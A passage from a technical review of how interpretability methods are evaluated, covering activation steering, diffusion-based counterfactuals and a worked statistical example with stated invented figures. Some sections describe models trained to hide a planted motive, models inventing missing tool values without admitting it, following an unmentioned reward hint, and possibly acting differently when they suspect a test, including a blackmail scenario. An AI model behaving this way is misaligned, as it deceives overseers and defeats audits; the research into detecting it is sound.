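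However, the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took NLA texts from the end of the line of code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the average difference from five texts. The model gave odd answers more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This result is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit does not introduce the answer it is supposed to produce. The model has to use the information that even numbers are penalised to choose an odd one.

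The random vector is an important control because the user had asked for an odd number. Without the reward in its prompt, Opus always gave an odd number, so any damage to its record of the reward could bring the odd answers back. The edited text did better than the random vector, but it may still have erased the reward without turning it into a penalty. Reversing the experiment would distinguish erasure from reversal. If the prompt penalised even numbers and the edit changed "penalty" to "reward", erasing the penalty would leave the answers odd, and only turning it into a reward would make them even.

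Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that small details of the prompt and the size of the reward change how often Opus gives even numbers, and that the experiment appears not to replicate on Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that a successful edit does not show what kind of state the researchers changed. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt that penalises even numbers. A belief, a record of the instructions and a simple leaning towards one answer would all respond to the edit in the same way.

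### Keeping activations within their normal range

If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, a strength of 0.5 makes the activation 12% longer and lowers its cosine similarity to the original to 0.89. At a strength of 1, the cosine similarity is 0.71. Perhaps no text would ever produce such an activation. The later layers were trained on activations that text produces, so their response to this one may reveal little about how the model normally decides. This could explain the strange completions about mice, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other causes, such as a plan spread over several tokens.

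Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, propose a remedy that works like an image generator. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a Llama language model, so that it learned which activations are normal. To repair a steered activation, they mix it with random noise and let the diffusion model remove the noise:

$$a_t=(1-t)\,a+t\,\epsilon$$

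Here $a$ is the steered activation after standardisation, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $t$ sets the proportions. They set $t$ to 0.5 and removed the noise in 20 steps. With more noise, the diffusion model can correct more unnatural features but also destroys more of the researcher's change.

They tested the repair on 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder. One direction was supposed to make the model write about scientific testing methods. Plain steering made it repeat the words "the determination of the method" in a loop, whereas the repaired activation produced a readable sentence about official testing methods. Across the 500 directions, a language-model judge rated the repaired outputs as more fluent than those from plain steering when both expressed the intended concept equally strongly. The repair improved steering towards a positive tone or a particular personality in the same way.

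The repair has its own prior, so it could remove the edit or add something to it. Researchers can partly guard against this by applying the same repair to unedited activations. When Luo and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they used a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The repair alone therefore does little harm on ordinary text, but it might do more harm to rare states. The diffusion model learned from web pages, so it could make an unusual but real activation, such as one that represents a plan to deceive, more ordinary.

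The generative model also only approximates the distribution of normal activations. Luo and colleagues compared generated and real activations using the Fréchet distance, the measure behind FID. For the same Llama model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. Fluent output after steering shows only that the intervention did not break the model, so it remains unclear whether the model uses that direction when nobody is steering it.

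### Changing a picture until the label changes

Researchers can also change the input instead of the network. If a classifier relies on the shape of an arch to recognise a steel bridge, changing the arch should change the label. A counterfactual image shows such a change, but searching for one by changing pixels directly tends to produce an adversarial image.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, therefore search the inputs of a diffusion model. The search adjusts the starting noise and the numbers that represent the text prompt, so every candidate is an image that the diffusion model can generate. Leaving out a second distance term that works on the diffusion model's compressed version of the image, the search looks for the image $\hat{x}$ with the highest value of

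$$\log p_{\text{cl}}(y\mid\hat{x})-w\,\|(1-S)\odot(\hat{x}-x^{*})\|^2$$

The first part rewards a high probability for the target label $y$. The second penalises differences from the original $x^{*}$, but only in the background, because the mask $S$ is close to 1 on the main object, which can therefore change as much as necessary.

Before the search starts, the program finds noise and prompt settings that reproduce the original photograph, then swaps the class name in the caption, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach". This gives the search a good starting point, but the diffusion model generates a cat before the classifier has any influence. The whiskers in the finished picture may therefore owe more to what the diffusion model learned about cats than to what the classifier learned. The picture generated from the swapped caption is a useful control, because only later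 changes can come from the classifier.

In a user study, people compared these counterfactuals with those of DVCE, an earlier method partly by the same researchers.

| Judgement | DiG-IN | DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| The image is realistic | 76% | 40% |
| It shows meaningful features of the target class | 81% | 64% |
| It changes mainly the class object | 89% | 74% |
| It is the better of the two | 60% | 18% |

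These ratings of appearance confirm that people can see the changes and make sense of them, which rules out the usual adversarial pattern, but they can't establish which visible changes the classifier responded to.

Real photographs provide better evidence than generated images, because an adversarial pattern would not turn up in photographs that nobody had optimised. Augustin and colleagues first generated images on which two classifiers disagreed as much as possible. One was CLIP, which labels a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name, and the other was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The generated images suggested that CLIP mistakes stone bridges for steel arch bridges and calls any spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon". The researchers then found real photographs of the same things. For two real arch bridges, CLIP gave "steel arch bridge" probabilities of 0.98 and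 0.99, while the ConvNeXt gave it 0.00.

Two photographs can show that an error occurs, but not how often. Augustin and colleagues report that CLIP mislabels 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges. When they generated counterfactuals that CLIP would correctly label as viaducts, the shape of the arch changed, so they infer that CLIP uses that shape to tell the two classes apart. Confirming this would require testing CLIP on photographs of both arch shapes in stone and in steel, to see whether its label depends on the shape or the material.

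The same search can test whether a background feature drives a decision. One neuron in a ResNet50 contributes to the label "fiddler crab" but seems to respond to sand. Augustin and colleagues searched for versions of a crab photograph that raised or lowered the neuron's response, this time preserving the crab and letting the background change. Lowering the response removed the sand, and the probability of "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04 even though the crab was still there. In a second photograph, it fell from 0.86 to 0.16. The label seems to have depended on the sand in these photographs, but the search could have changed other things too, so the next step would be to photograph fiddler crabs on other surfaces.

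Other examples suggest that a background can be enough to produce a label. The researchers took a photograph of a fireboat and strengthened a feature associated with the great white shark. Only the surface of the water changed noticeably, and the fireboat was still in plain view, but the classifier now labelled the image "great white shark".

The crab photographs also show why realistic changes matter. An older method that produced mostly artificial patterns raised the sand neuron's activation to 9.8, above the 5.7 that DiG-IN reached from the first photograph. But the probability of "fiddler crab" fell to 0.00, whereas DiG-IN's sandier picture raised it to 0.99. Someone who saw only the older method's images might have concluded that the neuron makes the label less likely.

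*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for such background features. It adjusts a text prompt until the images generated from it strongly activate both a chosen feature and a class. A segmentation program then measures what share of each image shows the class object. If the average over ten images is below a threshold, the method classifies the feature as spurious, meaning that it influences the label without being part of the object. In one example, images that maximised the score for "padlock" showed a wooden surface and no padlock. The result depends on the threshold, since a small but properly drawn padlock could fall below it, and on the segmentation program, which might miss a padlock in an unusual style. The result also describes the class in general, so a particular photograph of a padlock on a wooden door may still have received its label because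 of the padlock.

### Predicting what a model would have done without a hint

Deciding whether something caused an answer often requires knowing what the model would have answered without it. Bazzani and Mossing built a test in which this is known. Qwen3-8B sees 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The researchers ask the last question five times with the square and five times without it. If the model picks the marked option with the square and the correct one without it, the square influenced the answer. If it gives the same wrong answer either way, the square did not. A language model then has to use NLA texts written at the final square to tell the two groups apart.

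The definition of influence covers only hints that were necessary for the model's answer, so a hint that strengthened a wrong answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence.

Giving the NLA more layers or earlier tokens to read didn't improve the scores on this test, and neither did longer training. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If they are right, an NLA text could describe the activation perfectly and still not answer the causal question.

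A model can learn to make such predictions if it trains on the answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first run interpretability experiments on a frozen target model and then train a second model, the explainer, to predict their results. Two of their three tasks concern causes. In one, the target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change, and to what. In the other, it has to predict what happens to the answer to a multiple-choice question if the researchers remove a hint such as "Hint: B". These are the shares of predictions that were entirely correct when Qwen3-8B was the target:

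| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

The untrained model predicted a change from the hint only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers chose questions so that about half the answers changed. Asking a model directly whether a hint influenced it is therefore a poor test.

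The trained explainer had advantages that an NLA lacks. It received the whole question, while an NLA receives one activation, and its training rewarded correct predictions about hints. It may also have learned general rules, such as that hints change the answers to difficult questions more often, which produce good predictions without any insight into the particular case. The Llama explainer gives some idea of how well one model can predict another's behaviour, and Qwen's lead over it is the main evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

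That advantage may simply come from similar activations. The third task was to describe what a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B responds to. A trained copy of the same model scored 76 out of 100, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70, and the best version of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.

A score of this kind can be no more reliable than the method that supplied the answers. For the feature descriptions, the answers came from existing labels, which did slightly worse than the best trained explainers at predicting when a feature is active. For the hints, the answers are reliable, but getting them takes only one more run of the target model, so there is little reason to use an explainer. The approach is most useful where the real experiment is resource-intensive. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend checking these explanations with more rigorous methods whenever much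 depends on them.

### Finding a planted motive

Claims about motives are harder to test, because a motive may not correspond to any single change in the prompt. One solution is to train a model with a known motive and see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic's auditing game uses a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

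The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it did not know the original paper on the game. The agent could talk to the model and, in some runs, use an NLA. It won if its report established that the model knew its habits were documented errors of reward models. In a typical win, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA texts that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

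According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the model's hidden motive between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA did so less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Most audits with an NLA still failed, so a failed audit is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Repeating the audit would help, since if runs were independent and each had a 12% chance of success, ten runs would have a 72% chance of at least one success.

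But in a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten reports to believe. The game's only target does have a problem to find, so the results don't show how often an agent with an NLA would report a problem in a model without one. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but it helped them connect a habit with the idea behind it.

A win also doesn't quite prove that the idea causes the habits. The later training rewarded the 47 behaviours directly, so the model could add chocolate out of habit, without using its knowledge of the Oxford study. One check is whether the model also acts on the five preferences left out of that training. If it does, it is probably using what it read, and removing the reference to reward models from the NLA text should then weaken those behaviours.

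Bazzani and Mossing's fabrication test does include cases without fabrication. They wrote 62 office tasks, such as looking up a reference number, that are impossible because a tool is broken or some information is missing. They kept the episodes in which Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing value and didn't admit it, then checked whether NLA texts about that value showed signs that it was invented. One text, for example, mentioned "mock license records". Only about 1% of the texts from transcripts without fabrication triggered a false alarm. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing do not use the test to compare NLAs.

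Šekrst and Geld point out that planted answers exist only in models built to contain them. Researchers most need an NLA for hidden motives that nobody planted, where they have no known answer to check it against. Success with a planted motive supports using an NLA elsewhere only if natural motives leave similar traces. A motive that came from thousands of documents on a single subject may be unusually easy to put into words.

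### Testing for signs that a model suspects a test

Researchers had not planted an answer to whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and they could not observe one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore relied on their three predictions about real use, steering and more realistic prompts.

Signs of suspicion differed most clearly between tests and real use. Anthropic reports them in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

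These percentages follow the "any of 50" rule. If each text has an independent chance $p$ of being flagged, the chance for the transcript is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

By this calculation, one false alarm per thousand texts gives the figure of about 5% of transcripts mentioned earlier. False alarms in only 0.35% of texts would give 16%, and 0.6% would give 26%, so a small difference in the grader's error rate could produce differences of this size. The low rate on claude.ai shows that such errors are rare in ordinary conversations, but they may be more common in tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the hardest part of designing the grader was separating texts that refer to a test from texts that merely describe a task's format or subject. The grader flagged two coding transcripts from real use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, which doesn't show that the model thought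 it was being tested. A harder comparison would use real requests that look like tests, such as exam questions that students paste in for help.

For the steering experiment, the researchers recorded the difference in the model's activations between a prompt stating that it is being tested and a similar prompt that does not. Adding this difference raised the NLA's measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. The increase is partly a product of the method, because they added the difference at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA's output may only reflect what they added. The decrease is more informative because the subtraction removed signs that had appeared without any steering.

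The more realistic prompts lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Šekrst and Geld's objection that the activation may reflect only how artificial a prompt looks applies to all three experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The figures are therefore useful for comparing conditions, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested a fifth of the time.

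None of the three manipulations tests whether suspicion changed what Claude did. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined, and the NLA texts described the situation as a constructed scenario. To find out whether it declined because it suspected a test, researchers would have to steer it away from suspicion and count how often it then blackmails the engineer. They would also need to repeat this with random vectors of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size makes the model behave worse.

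## One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator has to decide what two methods, A and B, can be used for. Each comes from a different research group and turns an image classifier's activations into pictures. Both explain the same frozen dog-breed classifier, using activations from the same layer. All figures for the two methods are invented.

### Writing down the claim

Both groups say that their pictures show people why the classifier gave a photograph its label. That sentence combines three claims, and the evaluator sets a pass mark for each before generating any pictures:

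- The classifier represents the pictures and the photograph alike. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) must reach 0.5, and prediction agreement 75%, on 1,000 photographs that neither method saw in training.
- The pictures help people predict the classifier's labels. People must do better with them than with no pictures, and better than with the original photograph. A difference of 5 percentage points is the smallest that matters.
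- What people see in the pictures caused the label. Changing it must change the label more often than a similar but irrelevant change does.

The evaluator also names one main test, the comparison with no pictures. Bhatnagar (2026) did the same in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* when comparing two ways of getting correct images from a text-to-image model. Bhatnagar fixed a single primary test before generating any test images, and labelled as exploratory a human check added after the result.

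At this stage, nobody can claim anything for A or B.

### The matching error

Method A reaches an FVE of 0.85 and a prediction agreement of 93%. Method B reaches 0.62 and 81%. Both pass.

For a share $p$ of $n$ independent cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error and the 95% interval as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad p\pm1.96\times\text{SE}$$

A's agreement therefore has an interval of 91.4% to 94.6%, and B's of 78.6% to 83.4%. Both methods used the same photographs, so the evaluator can compare them photograph by photograph, which is more precise. Only A keeps the label on 150 photographs, and only B on 30. The difference is 12 points, with a standard error of

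$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.03-0.12^2}{1000}}\approx0.013$$

and an interval of 9.5 to 14.5 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would have given 9.1 to 14.9.

The evaluation so far shows that the classifier represents A's pictures much as it represents the photographs, and usually gives them the same labels as the photographs. The same is true of B's pictures, but to a lesser degree. If the evaluation stopped here, A would look like the better explanation.

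### Why the best sample is not typical

B's developers might object that they normally generate several pictures and keep the best. If each picture had an independent 81% chance of keeping the label, the chance that at least one of three did would be

$$1-(1-0.81)^3\approx99.3\%$$

That is well above A's 93%, although B has not changed. The real gain would be smaller, because some photographs are hard for every picture B makes.

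Scoring only the best of several outputs can reverse a ranking. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested video generators on 40 laboratory tasks, first with one video per task and then with the best of three. MiniMax H3's score rose from 55.3 to 57.8, while Seedance 2.0 gained 14.0 points and Wan 3.0 gained 11.1, which moved both ahead of MiniMax H3.

The gain also depends on whether a person or an automatic picker selects the image. Four fifths of Bhatnagar's prompts did not specify a position. For these, a person looking through up to three images from the basic model found a correct one about as often as the further-trained model produced a correct image on a single try. An automatic picker needed 16 images to do about as well.

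A best-of-three score is legitimate if users will always see the best of three pictures, chosen in the same way. The report must then state how many pictures were generated and how the best was chosen, and A must get the same number of attempts. Even then, discarding the other two pictures hides which details of the explanation vary between samples.

Extra samples are more useful for averaging. In one of Miller's examples, scoring two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and scoring four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from differences between the questions. Likewise, five pictures for each of 1,000 photographs do not count as 5,000 independent results.

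### Planning the inspection

A's pictures look like coloured textures with patches of fur. B's show sharp, well-formed dogs, and its huskies usually stand in snow. The evaluator then tests whether people learn anything from these pictures. Participants read the label that the classifier gave to a photograph and choose which of two new dog photographs it gives the same label. To help them choose, one group sees five of A's pictures, another sees five of B's, a third sees the original photograph, and a fourth gets no help.

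The number of trials depends on the smallest gap the study should detect. Zimmermann and colleagues found scores of 60% without images and 68% with synthetic ones, so 8 points is a realistic target. With 200 independent trials, a score of 68% has a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of about 61.5% to 74.5%. The comparison must also include the uncertainty in the other group's score. With 200 trials in each group, the interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 17.4 points, so the study could not show a difference between the groups.

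For two independent groups, the number of trials needed in each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Telling 68% from 60% would take about 560 trials per group, and telling 64% from 60% would take about 2,300. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this calculation.

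These figures assume independent trials, but one person's answers resemble each other, and so do different people's answers about one photograph. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, treats each answer as the sum of an overall average, a person's effect, a photograph's effect and a remainder. Suppose people account for 5% of the variance, photographs for another 5% and the remainder for 90%. If each person answers 20 trials and each photograph gets 10 answers in a group, the variance of the group's score, relative to independent trials, is

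$$20\times0.05+10\times0.05+0.90=2.4$$

All groups see the same photographs. If a hard photograph is equally hard for every group, the middle term cancels when the evaluator compares groups, which leaves 1.9. The study then needs about 1,070 trials per group instead of 560, or 54 people doing 20 trials each. The evaluator recruits 60 people per group, which gives each group 1,200 trials on 120 photographs.

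### What people learned from the pictures

People with no pictures choose correctly in 60% of trials, people with A's pictures in 61%, and people with B's in 70%. B's advantage over no pictures is 10 points, with an interval of 4.8 to 15.2, and A's is 1 point, with an interval of −4.4 to 6.4.

B is now ahead. The evaluator can conclude that B's pictures help people predict the labels better than the label name alone does. There is no evidence that A's pictures help, but they could still be useful, because A's interval includes gains above the 5-point mark. To show that two conditions are practically equal, the whole interval has to lie within limits set in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits and also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference would be a false alarm.

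### Resampling people and photographs

The intervals above rest on assumed shares of variance. With real data, the evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, or bootstrapping, the results:

1. Draw 60 people at random from each group's 60, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 120 photographs in the same way, and use this draw for every group.
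3. Keep the trials in which a drawn person judged a drawn photograph, counting repeats as often as they occur.
4. Recalculate the differences between the groups.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling participants and photographs shows how much the result depends on who took part and which photographs they saw. Resampling individual trials would ignore the similarity between trials that share a participant or a photograph, making the intervals too narrow.

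Owen notes that no bootstrap is exact for such data, and that drawing people and photographs separately overestimates the variance, usually mildly. The overestimate is larger here because the method counts the remainder three times and the remainder dominates. For a single group's score, Owen's formula gives a variance of 4.4, but the true value is 2.4. Drawing single trials gives about 1. Owen's suggested correction subtracts twice that value from 4.4, which gives about 2.4, matching the true variance.

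Ignoring that each rater judged many items can change an evaluation's conclusion. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to simulate comparisons of two models. One dataset contained 350 conversations that all 123 raters had judged. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored that raters judged many conversations, and 0.045 when it accounted for this. In a dataset of social media comments, accounting for repeated judgments by the same raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

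### The controls

The group that saw the original photograph chose correctly in 69% of trials. The group that saw B's pictures did 1 percentage point better, with an interval of −4.1 to 6.1 for the difference. B therefore fails the second part of its usefulness test, because its pictures may add nothing for someone who has the photograph. If the 1-point advantage is real, confirming it would take about 33,000 independent trials per group, and more if each rater completes several trials.

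A's result is more informative because the photograph raised people's scores by 9 points, which shows that the task can detect help when there is some. People also scored 8 points lower with A's pictures than with the photograph.

Four groups give six pairwise comparisons, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. The *evalci* library corrects for every pair, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out. One of its corrections, Holm's method, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on. After this correction, the four gaps of 8 points or more are statistically significant and the two gaps of 1 point are not.

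The evaluator next swaps in the activation from another photograph of the same breed. A's FVE drops from 0.85 to 0.25, and B's drops only from 0.62 to 0.44. Most of B's match therefore comes from drawing a typical dog of the right breed, while A's depends strongly on the particular photograph.

The controls strengthen A's claim about representation, which now covers individual photographs. For B, the evaluator can still say that the pictures help people who have only the label, but not that they add anything beyond what the photograph provides.

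### The intervention

B's images of huskies in snow suggest that the classifier uses snow to recognise the breed. The evaluator takes 200 photographs with snow that the classifier labels "husky" and replaces the snow with grass. As a control, the same editing program replaces the snow with different snow. The label changes in 29% of the photographs with grass and in 11% of those with new snow. The difference is 18 points, with an interval of 11.4 to 24.6, so snow influences the label, although 71% of the photographs keep the label when grass replaces the snow.

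If B's pictures showed why a particular photograph got its label, they should show snow more often for photographs whose label depended on it. In 44 photographs, replacing the snow with grass changed the label, but replacing it with new snow did not. B's pictures show snow for 84% of these and 83% of the others, so they reproduce the snow about equally often whether or not the label depended on it.

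For B, the evaluator can add only that its pictures suggested a cause, which an experiment then confirmed for some photographs. The photographs alone might have suggested the same cause. Nobody could name a feature in A's pictures, so there was nothing to change in an experiment, and A's causal claim remains untested. Neither group can say that its pictures show people why the classifier gave a photograph its label.

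### A reporting table

The evaluator can fit the results on one page. Every figure in the table is invented.

| Test | A | B | Comparison | Difference and 95% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE, 1,000 photographs | 0.85 | 0.62 | Always guessing the mean: 0 | A: 0.85 (0.84 to 0.86); B: 0.62 (0.60 to 0.64) | The classifier represents pictures and photographs alike at this layer, more closely for A |
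| Prediction agreement, same photographs | 93% | 81% | A against B | 12 points (9.5 to 14.5) | The labels usually match, more often for A |
| FVE with another photograph's activation | 0.25 | 0.44 | FVE with the photograph's own activation | A: −0.60 (−0.62 to −0.58); B: −0.18 (−0.20 to −0.16) | A's match depends on the photograph, B's mostly on the breed |
| People's predictions, 60 people per group | 61% | 70% | No pictures: 60% | A: +1 (−4.4 to 6.4); B: +10 (4.8 to 15.2) | B's pictures help people who have only the label |
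| The same predictions | 61% | 70% | Original photograph: 69% | A: −8 (−13.2 to −2.8); B: +1 (−4.1 to 6.1) | No added value over the photograph for either |
| Labels changed by replacing snow with grass, 200 photographs | No feature to test | 29% | Replacing snow with new snow: 11% | 18 points (11.4 to 24.6) | Snow influences some labels |
| Snow in the pictures where the label depended on snow | No feature to test | 84% | Where it did not: 83% | 1 point (−12 to 13) | None |

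The report should give the original claim, the layer, the rule for choosing samples, the pass marks and any departures from the plan above the table. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a similar form for new metrics, and two of its fields would be useful here. In the first, the evaluator explains how a method could score well without improving the property of interest. FVE could do this on B by drawing a typical dog of the right breed. In the second, the evaluator states which property takes priority when metrics disagree, and why.

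### One score or several

The overall ranking of the two methods depends on how people's accuracy is scaled. The average of FVE, agreement and people's accuracy is 0.80 for A and 0.71 for B. But people score 60% without pictures, so it is just as reasonable to rescale their accuracy, setting 0 to their score without pictures and 1 to their score with the original photograph. The averages are then 0.63 for A and 0.85 for B. Neither average shows that the broad claim failed for both methods.

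Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, found such reversals among real systems that answer questions and select sentences to support their answers. One system came fourth of the ten real systems on the official combined score, third on people's usability ratings, and last on a score for how well answers and explanations fit together. The official score's correlation with people's ratings also fell over successive 12-month windows, from moderately positive to weak and sometimes negative, perhaps because developers were optimising for the score.

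They recommend reporting several scores without averaging them. If a ranking is needed, they put a system in the first group if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A and B would both be in that group. This avoids choosing weights, but it can be too lenient. When Schuff and colleagues ranked 15 systems by human ratings, the first group had eight members, including an artificial one that gave random answers with correct supporting sentences.

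A single score can still be useful. A developer comparing 500 settings overnight needs a program that can pick one, and a company that can run only one method has to choose. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) combines several quality metrics through weighted rankings because the metrics conflict. Weights at least make the trade-off explicit, whereas someone who chooses after reading seven rows of results may weigh them without saying how.

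In a combined score, a strong result on one test can make up for failure on another. With enough weight on FVE, A would come first even if its pictures helped nobody. Evaluators can limit this problem by setting a minimum for each essential property and ranking only the methods that meet every minimum. Tuning also tends to select settings that exploit weaknesses in the score, so the developer should test the chosen setting again on new photographs and with new participants, and report each result separately.
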